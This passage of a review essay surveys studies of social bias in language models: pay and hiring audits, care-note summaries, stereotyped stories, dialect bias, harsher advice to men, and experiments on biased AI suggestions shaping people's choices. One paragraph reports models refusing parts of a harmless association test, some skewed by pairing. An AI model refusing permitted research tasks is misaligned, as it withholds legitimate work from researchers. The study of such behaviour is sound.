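Keita and colleagues found a pay gap in the same direction, again mostly in older models. They had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether the model played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. But the men's résumés also contained words like "decisive" where the women's had words like "empathetic", so the researchers varied the name and the wording separately on 300 of the résumés. When the wording stayed the same, a man's name, title and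 pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by about $900 to $1,200 a year in three of the four models tested. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant effect. Differences by race were less consistent between models.

Whether a lower salary figure for a woman is a mistake depends partly on what the model was asked. A prediction of her salary may be lower because women earn less on average, and on the accuracy view a good prediction can take that into account. But an employer who asks a model what to offer her is setting her pay, and following a lower figure would help create the gap that the model predicted. Gerszberg and colleagues asked for an offer, while Keita and colleagues asked for an estimate.

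The wording of a job advertisement can also affect which gender models favour. Kitahara and Yamaguchi asked six small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The profile gave the candidate's gender or race but no qualifications. For advertisements with words like "competitive" and "decisive", men averaged very slightly higher than women (6.85 against 6.72). Women averaged higher than men (7.53 against 7.11) for advertisements with words like "collaborative" and "supportive".

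For race, they compared inclusive advertisements, some of which welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, with ones that asked for "seamless cultural fit" or a polished style:

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi say that the second kind of wording penalizes non-white candidates, because their scores fell further. But those scores started higher, and white candidates had the lowest average under both wordings. Mistral was the exception, scoring non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones when the advertisement stressed cultural fit.

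A human careers adviser might react similarly. An advertisement that welcomes minorities gives the adviser a reason to recommend the job to minority candidates, and a friend might warn a Black candidate about a firm that wants people who resemble its current staff. The models were recommending jobs to candidates, so their scores don't show whom they would hire. The profiles listed no qualifications, so the models had little to go on except race or gender, which probably made the gaps larger than they would be with a full résumé.

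### Records that other people act on

A model can influence a decision by writing the records that the decision-maker relies on. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for invented applicants, identified by name, in 54 occupations. On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. According to US census data, working women and men do not differ systematically in age, so the model wasn't simply copying the workforce.

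Guilbeault and colleagues then had the same model score the résumés out of 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's, so older men scored highest. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. The invented ages had little effect on the scores. With name and occupation held constant, each extra year of age added about 0.04 points, so 1.6 years would add less than a tenth of a point. A missing year of experience could matter much more to an employer that strictly requires a minimum amount of experience.

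Most people who ask a chatbot for help with a résumé presumably supply their own work history, and this study doesn't show that the model would shorten it by a year. The risk is greater when a model fills in details the user left out, as ChatGPT did in the 2023 reference letters.

Models also summarize records that people use to allocate care. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used Llama 3 to create matching male and female versions of real notes about 617 older people in London, then had four models summarize both versions.

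Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in tone, topics or individual words. BART and T5, both from 2019, showed some differences, and Google's Gemma, released in 2024 like Llama 3, showed the most. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man was described as having "a complex medical history" and the woman as living alone in a town house. In another, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications".

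Gemma was mostly leaving out women's problems, not inventing problems for men. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary used a term that was not in the original note. The overall difference was fairly modest. Words about physical health were about 5% more common in Gemma's summaries for men, and words about mental health were about 8% more common.

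Gemma's summaries of women were also more positive in tone. Authorities allocate care according to need, so a positive summary could deprive a woman of help that she would otherwise get. An auditor who measured only tone could miss this and conclude that the model favoured women. In a reference letter, the same tone might help her, so it is hard to say which group a model favours without knowing what the text is for.

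Rickman didn't test whether care managers would make different decisions, and expects in-person assessments to correct some first impressions. Still, two models from the same year behaved very differently on the same notes. A local authority that chose Llama 3 over Gemma could avoid most of the problem Rickman found in this test. Llama 3 may have had a slight advantage, though, because it had also prepared the notes.

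Sometimes a name changes a record without consistently helping or hurting any group. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected nearly a million résumé summaries from four models. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that judged the candidate's fit for a job. The facts hardly changed with the name, but the judgment sometimes did. When Llama summarized one candidate for a chief executive job, it wrote about "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, and about "staff management" and "fiscal accountability" under a Black man's name.

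Nghiem and colleagues then had two of the four models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, score the candidates, first from the résumés and then from summaries that Gemma had written. With a pass mark of 6 out of 10, they compared the results for every pair of names on the same candidate:

| What the scoring model saw | Results that differed, GPT-4o-mini scoring | Results that differed, Gemma scoring |
|---|---|---|
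| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Scores from the fourth sentence alone depended more on the name but gave little or no consistent advantage to any group. An audit that compared only group averages would miss this dependence on the name. Scores from the whole summary, which an employer would normally see, were about as stable as those from the résumé.

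Much of the instability also seems to have little to do with race or gender. In 72% to 88% of cases where changing the name made a large difference to the fourth sentence, rerunning the model with the same name also made a large difference. A candidate might reasonably object, on grounds other than discrimination, to a decision that depends on which run the employer happened to use.

### What would settle the question

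Nearly all of these studies are paired audits, so they measure direct discrimination by the model being tested. In Gao and colleagues' results, several models give a Black applicant a slightly better chance than a white applicant with the same file. That preference could be smaller or larger than any disadvantage already in the files, so the results don't show which group does better overall.

The studies of records come closer to testing systemic discrimination, since a care manager could use Gemma's summary as evidence. But Guilbeault and Rickman did not examine any human decisions, and Nghiem and colleagues used models as the judges. Bohren and colleagues' experiment with reference letters did include human hiring managers, but the candidates were fictitious and no one was hired.

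Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, designed a test that covers more of the gap. They didn't give identical files to every group. Instead, they built 60,800 résumés for five occupations from American survey data, so that education and experience differ between groups roughly as they do in the population. They then divide a model's total gap into parts:

Total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through name and address

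Qualifications here mean education and years of experience. Yu and colleagues associate the part of the gap explained by qualifications with "business necessity", since American law may let an employer prefer better-qualified applicants even if this produces a gap. But if discrimination kept some applicants from gaining experience, that part also includes systemic discrimination. The method can't separate the two because the data include no independent measure of how well each person could do the job. First names on the résumés were assigned by gender and age but not by race, so they don't include the distinctively Black first names that earlier audits used.

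To close the gap, researchers would need to follow real applicants from application to hiring decision. They could recruit people from different groups and measure their ability directly, for example with a paid trial of the work. Half of the applicants, chosen at random, would write their applications with the chatbots they normally use, and their referees would write references the same way. The other applicants and their referees would write without chatbots. A model would screen the applications, and then human managers would choose whom to hire.

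The researchers could then compare the chances of equally able people from different groups. If the gap were larger in the half that used chatbots, the chatbots would have added to the disadvantage. The researchers could also swap the names on copies of some applications to see how much of the gap arose during screening and how much was already in the files.

Such a study would have to be very large, because real applicants don't come in identical pairs. If about half of them pass, researchers need roughly 9,800 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap in pass rates. To detect a 2-point difference between the gap with chatbots and the gap without them, they need about 78,000 people in total. Few organizations see that many applicants, other than very large employers and companies that screen applicants for many employers.

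## Do models still stereotype in stories, answers and advice?

Researchers can test for stereotyping in short stories by asking a model for the same story thousands of times and recording whom it puts in each role. This can reveal distributional stereotyping, a pattern across many stories that no single story would show.

### Stories that leave identity open

For *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, all in use in 2023. The prompts never mentioned race, gender or sexuality, so the models were free to fill in those details. The researchers call this a "laissez-faire" setting. Half the prompts described one character or an equal pair, such as a student who excels in science. The other half added a difference in power, such as a star student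 who mentors a struggling one. The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and race from first names. If 75% of people with a name are white, a character with that name adds 0.75 to the count of white characters.

They then calculated two ratios:

Representation ratio = group's share of characters ÷ group's share of the US population

Subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate roles ÷ group's share of dominant roles

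The name Maria shows how the second ratio works. Fifteen school prompts, each run 1,000 times on five models, produced 75,000 stories in which one student helps another. Maria was the struggling student in 13,580 of them (18.1%) and the star in 364 (0.49%), a ratio of about 37. For Sarah, the most common white woman's name, the ratio was 0.54, so she was the star about twice as often as she was the struggling student.

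In one of Claude 2's stories, John is the best student in his Spanish class and tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico and speaks Spanish as her first language.

The direction of the bias depended on the setting. Women were mostly portrayed as star students at school and as subordinates at work. Asian women had a ratio of 0.45 at school and 3.75 at work, while Asian men had a ratio of 7.70 at school. In stories about heterosexual couples with unequal finances, the man was the richer partner 66% of the time.

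The abstract's claim that the models were "hundreds to thousands of times more likely to omit or subordinate" minority characters is true only of the extreme cases. The median representation ratios for racial minorities ran from 0.22 to 0.66, so these groups appeared between a fifth and two-thirds as often as expected from the census. The largest subordination ratio, about 1,309 for Latino boys in Claude 2's school stories, is high partly because they were so rarely the star. Juan, for example, was the star 12 times across all the models and the struggling student 2,213 times, so 12 more stories with him as the star would have halved his ratio.

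The prompts may also have made the gap larger by describing only the dominant character as American, such as "an American star student" who mentors "a struggling student", or an American software developer who mentors a new employee. A model could reasonably guess that the other character comes from abroad, which might explain some of the immigrants in subordinate roles. That wouldn't be much better, since the model would still be treating "American" as a hint that someone is called John and not Juan.

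### Newer models in ten languages

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of 23 newer models from ten providers. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as their religion or income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model made up the rest. There were 79 possible facts, so each model wrote 79 × 36 = 2,844 stories in each of ten languages, making about 650,000 stories across all the models. Other models then extracted the characters' age, job, education and other details from the stories.

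To find associations, the researchers compared how common a trait was among characters with the fixed attribute and among all characters:

Lift(a, b) = P(b given a) ÷ P(b)

In a made-up example, if 4% of all characters worked in finance but 10% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 2.5. Le Jeune and colleagues kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. They found 1,580 such associations and had 247 people in Britain rate whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype.

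Every model produced harmful associations by this standard, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Each also produced about 200 harmless ones. All 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often. Twelve associated Jewish characters with finance, and ten associated rich characters with being Jewish. Only three gave women administrative jobs at more than twice the usual rate. Larger and more capable models did no better than others. Choosing the unbiased answer from a list is evidently much easier for models than writing an unbiased set of stories. Models of this generation do extremely well on older tests. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes.

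These counts show that newer models still produce stereotypes, but not how often a user would see one. In the finance example, 90% of Jewish characters would work in other fields. The cut-off is also harder to reach for common traits than for rare ones. If half of all characters are women, even a job that the model gives only to women has a lift of exactly 2, so the method could miss quite strong gender stereotypes. The link from administrative jobs to women still reached the cut-off in all ten languages, so it must be strong, unless women were scarce in the stories generally.

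Stereotypes also varied with the language of the prompt. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. They portrayed rural characters as illiterate almost exclusively in languages associated with developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch prompts produced similar stereotypes, although Dutch isn't closely related to the other two, which suggests that models pick up regional prejudices and not just patterns in the language itself. A developer who tests only in English would miss many of these stereotypes.

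Stories about talking animals are a useful comparison because there are no real demographics for the characters to reflect. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six leading models to complete stories about seven kinds of talking animal. The University of Washington (2026) reported that 57% of the characters were gender-neutral or had no stated gender, 41% were male and 2% were female. Of the characters with a gender, about 95% were male. Human authors also tend to make animals male, though less strongly. In 300 popular children's books that Walsh had studied earlier, most kinds of animal were usually male, but cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female.

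### Association tests and the length of reasoning

In the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure implicit bias, people sort words by pressing keys as fast as they can. Most people are slower when one key stands for both "women" and "career" than when it stands for "women" and "family". *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) adapted this test for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Lee and Lai instructed a model to always put men under "career" and women under "family", or the reverse, and then gave it a name such as Steve to sort. Instead of measuring reaction time, they counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model produced as it reasoned.

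Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used more tokens for the counter-stereotypical pairings in most tests. For o3-mini, the average increase was 53%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens for the stereotypical pairings in the tests about race and gender, but behaved like the others in the test about flowers and insects.

The token counts show that the models process the two kinds of instruction differently, but the task only required following an instruction, so the counts don't show that a model would treat Steve differently from Amy in a story or a reference letter. A model may also write more for reasons other than prejudice, such as "insects are pleasant" being an unusual thing to read. Claude may have written more about stereotypical pairings because it was considering whether to go along with them, as a careful person might. About 88% of its reasoning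 touched on bias, compared with under 4% for the other models whose reasoning Lee and Lai could read.

But that explanation is incomplete. Claude recognised the test by name nearly three times as often in the counter-stereotypical condition, where it wrote less. Lee and Lai attribute the reversal to safety training but leave the exact mechanism open.

Refusals are easier to interpret because users see them. Claude refused 21% of the requests, and 84% of its refusals were for stereotypical pairings. OpenAI's o3-mini refused only 6%, but 85% of its refusals were for counter-stereotypical pairings. A user who met these refusals would find it easier to get o3-mini to repeat a stereotype than to contradict one. Nearly all the refusals came from tests that paired racial groups with pleasant and unpleasant words, so this pattern may not extend to other subjects.

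A simpler test asks the model to label each word in a list with one of two names, such as Ben or Julia. The score is the share of career words that went to Ben, plus the share of home words that went to Julia, minus 1. If the shares are 80% and 70%, the score is 0.5, and a model with no leaning would score zero. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that letting models reason before they answer lowers such scores for some models and not others. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found no significant reduction from reasoning in ten models. They also found that models with stronger associations made more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. This link is a better reason to take association tests seriously than the scores alone, although the medical tasks were also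 tests, not real care.

### Dialect

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models given text in African American English, with no mention of race, showed negative stereotypes about its speakers. According to the abstract, these stereotypes were more negative than any about African Americans that experiments had recorded in people. The models were also more likely to suggest that speakers of the dialect be given low-prestige jobs, convicted of crimes and sentenced to death. When asked about African Americans directly, the same models were much more positive.

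One difficulty with this result is that listeners associate African American English with Black speakers and also give it less prestige than Standard American English. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji that was designed to separate race from prestige. They added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which are both spoken by Nigerians but differ in prestige. A model should rate these two alike if it judges only by race, but prefer the standard variety if it judges by prestige.

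Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties. They measured how strongly ten open-weight models connected the writer with words such as "reliable" or "shady" when judging a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Housing is a sensible subject because earlier telephone experiments found that American landlords offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black, often before asking about their income. The study produced more than half a million scores, but they all come from those 260 sets, so it is less certain that the result would hold for other writing.

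In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah says that the bias is in the probabilities a model assigns to words and not in the text it produces, so ordinary testing of outputs won't catch it. This seems too strong, because chatbots usually choose words partly at random, according to those probabilities. If a model gave "reliable" a 30% chance for one dialect and 25% for another, the word would appear in about 5 more texts out of every 100, and someone who collected enough texts would notice. If the difference never changed any text or decision, it is hard to see whom it would harm. Abdullah is right, though, that reading a handful of outputs wouldn't reveal the bias.

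Models can also misrepresent a dialect when they write in it. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared 272 interviews with native speakers to 1,000 invented by each of three models. The table gives uses per 10,000 sentences.

| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
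| Multiple negatives ("I don't never have no problems") | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Habitual "be" ("He be doing too much", meaning he always does) | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

Gemma and Llama overused "ain't", probably the feature that outsiders know best, and underused the other two features. GPT-4o-mini almost never used "ain't" and rarely used multiple negatives, but it left out "is" and "are" (as in "Your mama a weight-lifter") about 633 times per 10,000 sentences, compared with 355 for people. In the interviews, each model was told only to play an African American from a particular city and speak naturally, not to use the dialect. Many African Americans don't use it, so a low count isn't obviously an error. When told to write tweets in the dialect, Gemma used habitual "be" 36 times per 10,000 sentences, fairly close to the 44 in real tweets.

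The life stories in the invented interviews are more worrying than the grammar. Dunlap and McCoy read ten from each model and often found absent fathers, gangs and poverty, with basketball or the army as the way out. Some also expressed pride in Black history or described mentoring younger people. An automatic measure of tone would have missed the problem, because text from all three models was slightly more positive on average than that of the real speakers. The researchers didn't ask for the life story of a white person from the same city, so it is unclear how much of the hardship comes from race and how much from a general tendency to make life stories interesting.

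Models can remove features of other varieties of English when they edit someone's writing. SmarterArticles' *Kindly Do the Needful* (2026) reports on a study by Satyam Kumar Navneet, Joydeep Chandra and Yong Zhang of how many markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English survive rewriting. Across 22,350 outputs, models removed about 10% of the markers, ranging from 3.5% for Qwen3-8B to 20.5% for Mistral-7B. A banker in Lagos who asks for a more professional email may want those markers removed, and on the accuracy view the model has then done its job. It hasn't if she only wanted her spelling checked. Even if every user wants the change, the edits may make Nigerian English seem less and less suited to business.

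### Replies that depend on how the user writes

*When 'I think' costs you* (Dobson, 2026) reports research from Johns Hopkins University in which chatbots produced less polished workplace writing when the prompt used language more common among women. This may be because models copy the tone of a request, so a tentative question gets a tentative email.

A man who wrote the same tentative request would presumably get the same email. The model would then pass a test that swaps names, and someone who holds the equal-treatment view might see nothing wrong. On the structural view, it matters that women would get the weaker email more often. The model is also at fault on the accuracy view, because a person who asks for a professional email wants one however they phrase the request.

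Worse replies are easier to identify for factual questions, because these have right answers and the harm of a wrong one doesn't depend on any theory of stereotypes. MIT News describes a study of three models that are now old, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. They sometimes gave less accurate answers to users who had weaker English, had less formal education or came from outside the United States. The models also refused these users' questions more often and were sometimes condescending.

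Praise is harder to classify. In a Stanford study, four models gave feedback on 600 middle-school essays, then 12 more times with added details about the writer, such as race, gender or motivation. According to WIA Report's *Study Finds AI Models Give Girls More Praise and Less Constructive Criticism*, the models gave girls more praise and less criticism than boys for the same work. Fox News quotes the analysis as finding the same for Black, Hispanic and Asian students, and adds that the models used "powerful" only for Black students.

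These models favour girls and minorities on a measure of friendliness. But the boys may have had the more useful feedback, because a student who never hears what is wrong with an essay will find it harder to write a better one. The study did not need to mention the students' identity as it did, and most teachers presumably wouldn't, but a chatbot that a student uses every day might have that information anyway.

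### Advice that blames men more

The best evidence of a bias against men in open-ended text comes from *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 1,298 scenarios in which a user admits to doing something wrong and asks whether it was reasonable. In one, the user secretly diverted money that a couple had set aside to feed their bees. Each scenario had two versions, one starting "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the replies for harsh wording, empathy and how far they put the full blame on the user.

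All ten models were harsher on men in conflicts between partners. The table shows the full-blame score, out of 100, for four of them:

| Model | Partner conflicts: man / woman | Public conflicts: man / woman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90 / 68 | 78 / 76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89 / 67 | 61 / 51 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 77 / 39 | 71 / 68 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 96 / 88 | 84 / 83 |

Across all ten models, which are current or fairly recent, the gap averaged 23 points in partner conflicts and 6 points in public ones, such as a dispute with a colleague. These gaps are much larger than those in the hiring audits.

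In the partner conflicts, however, the victim's gender changed along with the user's, because the man had wronged a girlfriend and the woman had wronged a boyfriend. The models could have been reacting to the victim's gender as well as the user's. In the public conflicts, only the user's gender changed, and the gap was much smaller. A version with same-sex couples would help separate the two effects.

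Men's violence towards women is, on average, more dangerous than the reverse, but this doesn't seem to explain the blame gap. The gap was smallest for scenarios involving minor violence (19 points) and largest for invasions of privacy (26 points), where a man has no obvious advantage in strength. The pattern suggests something closer to a general assumption that men are at fault.

The scoring model might also have been biased, since a reply that mentions "your girlfriend" can reveal the user's gender. Si and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4 and found differences in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons, though GPT-5.4 could share the bias. Three people provided a better check by comparing 200 pairs of replies without being told the user's gender. Their majority judgment agreed with the model's scores about 80% of the time, so the scores seem to reflect real differences in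 the replies.

On the equal-treatment view, this is discrimination against men. People who hold the structural view could accept the same numbers and still see a stereotype of women in them. The replies to women used more therapeutic language and did more to explain the user's behaviour, as if a woman who controls her boyfriend's money must be anxious, while a man who controls his girlfriend's has simply made a choice. The woman's boyfriend is also worse off if the model responds so gently that it doesn't tell her to stop.

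### What counts as a stereotype, and who decides

These studies use different standards of comparison. Shieh and colleagues compared the mix of characters with the US census. For power, they assumed that each group should be equally common among stars and strugglers, a ratio of 1. Someone who holds the accuracy view could object that realistic stories would reflect real differences in school results between groups. Those differences might justify a ratio slightly above 1, but none comes close to 37.

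The objection that stories may reflect real conditions is stronger for some of the associations in *StereoTales*. In all ten languages, models made poor characters disabled unusually often. Disabled people are more likely to be poor in many countries, partly because employers don't hire them, and a novelist who wrote about this might be praised for honesty. If almost every poor character in a model's stories were disabled, readers could reasonably call that a caricature. But there is no agreed point at which realism becomes a stereotype.

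Le Jeune and colleagues left it to British raters, about 90% of whom were white, to decide which associations were harmful. They chose a single country because they expected people from different cultures to disagree and make the results less clear. That makes the ratings more consistent, but anyone judging whether a stereotype about Hindus, for example, is harmful would need to know about that disagreement. British raters may not recognise an insult that is obvious in India. Only about eight people rated each association, so replacing one or two of them could have changed whether it counted as harmful.

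The researchers had the 23 models rate the same associations. The models' ratings correlated moderately with people's (0.62), but the models rated stereotypes about religion, age, education and income as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful. This may be because developers and researchers have paid far more attention to gender than to poverty.

### Test prompts and real requests

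Few people use a chatbot as these tests do, by asking for the same hundred-word story a thousand times or having it match names such as Steve with words such as "family". People who want advice about a relationship usually describe it at length, and they may not begin by stating their gender or admit that they were clearly in the wrong. The extra detail leaves the model less to fill in, so stereotypes may affect its answer less. Requests for children's stories are probably closer to the tests, because products such as Google's Gemini Storybook let a parent type a short request and get a whole book.

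Studies of real conversations have found smaller effects. For example, OpenAI found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases when it changed users' names. But that method compares responses to different users, so it would miss stereotyping by a model that gave everyone a story about John rescuing Maria. To measure that kind of stereotyping in ordinary use, researchers would have to collect a large sample of the stories people request and count who appears in them and in which roles.

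## Does biased text change what people think and do?

Suppose a chatbot gives most of its users a story in which John rescues Maria. On the structural view, this matters largely because readers may absorb the stereotype and later act on it. Experiments testing this show that people readily follow biased suggestions while they can see them. There is much less evidence that the suggestions change people's beliefs about a group, or that any change outlasts the experiment.

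### Beliefs about a group

One of the largest tests used pictures rather than text. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which 1,881 people used a simulated image generator. The researchers controlled how many women and men appeared when someone asked for, say, a physicist. An implicit association test then measured how strongly participants linked brilliance with men. Stereotypical pictures did not raise this bias above its level in people who had seen only objects such as DVDs, but counter-stereotypical pictures lowered it.

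Familiarity seems to have reduced the stereotype's effect here, while a page of female physicists was unusual enough for readers to notice. But when a model repeats the stereotype, readers miss out on text that could have weakened it. A score on an association test taken a few minutes later is still weak evidence of how someone will treat a female colleague.

Text had a much larger effect in Allan, Azcona and colleagues' *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), though on a different measure. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and picked the two or three character traits that best fitted each face. Other people had already rated the traits on a five-point scale from typically female to typically male. A participant's bias was the average rating of the traits they chose for men, minus the average for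 women. Everyone judged 24 faces alone, then 24 new ones with advice they believed came from an AI system.

In the first two experiments, the advice consisted of highlighted traits. In the other two, it was a description of about 30 words that GPT-3.5 wrote from traits the researchers supplied. Participants were biased towards stereotypes from the start. Stereotypical advice strengthened this bias, and advice that swapped the stereotypes reversed it. In the second experiment, the two groups ended up 2.6 standard deviations apart, a very large difference for a psychology experiment. Neutral descriptions removed the starting bias in the third experiment, but not in the fourth, where GPT-3.5 was free to reword the traits.

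Allan and colleagues also report that counter-stereotypical advice spread less well. In the second experiment, people who received stereotypical advice ended with a bias 46% as strong as the advice itself, compared with 29% for counter-stereotypical advice. But both figures include people's initial bias. If everyone began with a stereotypical bias 8% as strong as the advice, and either kind of advice shifted them by 38% of its strength, the results would be 46% and 30%. Counter-stereotypical advice may therefore have been about as persuasive, but it had to offset the initial bias first. Participants did show some sign of resisting it, since they took advice about men less often when it recommended typically female traits, though they showed no such difference for advice about women.

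Participants could tell almost nothing about a person's character from a face, so they had little reason to reject a highlighted answer. The sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and the advice stayed on the screen while participants chose. The experiments can't show whether anyone left with a different opinion of women.

The best evidence that a writing tool can change people's opinions concerns policy, not social groups. In Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues' *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), 2,582 people wrote short essays, some with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set to favour one side. The first experiment was about standardized testing in schools. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) reports that people who used the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to the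 side it favoured, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without it. Reading a list of the tool's arguments had a smaller effect.

Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. These users weren't a random group and probably liked testing less than the others to begin with. That should have made a shift towards testing harder to see, so the result is fairly convincing. The second experiment recorded people's views on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty weeks in advance, and again found that they moved towards the tool's side. Most users thought the tool was balanced, and warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

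Stereotypes may be harder to shift than these policy opinions, because everyone has a lifetime's experience of men and women, while many people have never thought much about standardized testing. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) reviews research in which counterexamples briefly reduced people's implicit bias but rarely changed it for long. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not follow people for weeks afterwards, so the changes in policy opinions may not have lasted either.

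### Choices among what a tool offers

A tool can affect what people produce without changing what they think. If three of the four pictures it offers for "nurse" show women, someone who picks one at random will use a picture of a woman 75% of the time.

*Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* tested this in five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults, alongside a field study of 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva. People chose stereotypical content more often when more of the options were stereotypical, and their own biases also contributed. When they knew about the stereotypes, they sometimes corrected choices they considered harmful, but not ones that seemed harmless. This seriously limits how well awareness can remedy distributional stereotyping, because a single picture of a female nurse is harmless, so a person choosing one picture has nothing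 to correct.

Baumler and Daumé studied the same kind of influence in writing. They asked 414 people to continue short stories, with or without a tool that suggested the next word, as a phone keyboard does. The researchers had instructed the tool to favour either stereotypical or counter-stereotypical characters. The table shows how many male characters people wrote for each female one.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
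|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Stereotypical suggestions had no significant effect. So few people wrote about a female president that a handful of stories could account for the jump for presidents. Counter-stereotypical suggestions did change the stories, but people overrode suggestions of women more often, so men still outnumbered women when the tool suggested only women. About 26% of American detectives are women. Baumler and Daumé estimate that the tool would have to suggest a woman 52% of the time to get that share in people's stories.

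This fits Sim and colleagues' result with pictures. In both studies, stereotypes added little to what people already had in mind, while anti-stereotypes had some effect.

The pattern was different when the assistant could write whole passages. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) gave 123 undergraduates a short biography of a student and asked for a career plan of at least 200 words. The biographies had male and female versions that were otherwise identical. Some participants wrote alone, some used Llama 3.3 with neutral instructions, and some used the same model with hidden instructions to steer men and women towards stereotypical careers.

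| Assistant | Agentic sentences, essays about men | Agentic sentences, essays about women | Essays recommending a career typical of the person's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Neutral | 68% | 64% | 39% |
| Biased | 72% | 48% | 71% |

The biased assistant made the essays about women less agentic and left those about men much as they were. Its effect on careers is also clear. It is less certain that the biased assistant widened the gap in agentic language beyond what students produced alone. The gap was 24 points with the biased assistant and 12 points without an assistant, a difference of only about 1.7 standard errors. The evidence that the gap was wider with the biased assistant than with the neutral one is much stronger, partly because students who used the neutral assistant showed almost no gap. An assistant may therefore reduce stereotyping if it is less biased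 than its users.

The students also reduced the bias. Essays the biased model wrote alone had a gap of 34 points, while those the students wrote with its help had a gap of 24. Because the students could copy from the assistant, the 24-point gap doesn't measure how much they had come to agree with it.

None of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions. Hossain and colleagues take this as a sign that people can internalize stereotypes without knowing it. But each student wrote about only one person. A student writing about a woman never saw what the assistant would have suggested for a man with the same biography, so even an alert student could have missed the bias.

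### Decisions made with a model's advice

Employers often defend screening software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how much protection this gives. They had 528 Americans choose three of five candidates to interview, with four minutes to read the résumés. Two of the four qualified candidates were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. A fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Each participant did this once without advice and three times with recommendations from a simulated AI system. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager:

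| Recommendations | Shortlists with a white majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% |
| White candidates favoured 74% of the time | 75% |
| White candidates always favoured | 90% |
| Non-white candidates favoured 74% of the time | 25% |
| Non-white candidates always favoured | 9% |

People copied moderate bias almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. A valid shortlist contained three of the four qualified candidates, so the 90% figure means that each white candidate got an interview about 95% of the time and each non-white candidate about 55%. Without advice, candidates from either group got one about 75% of the time.

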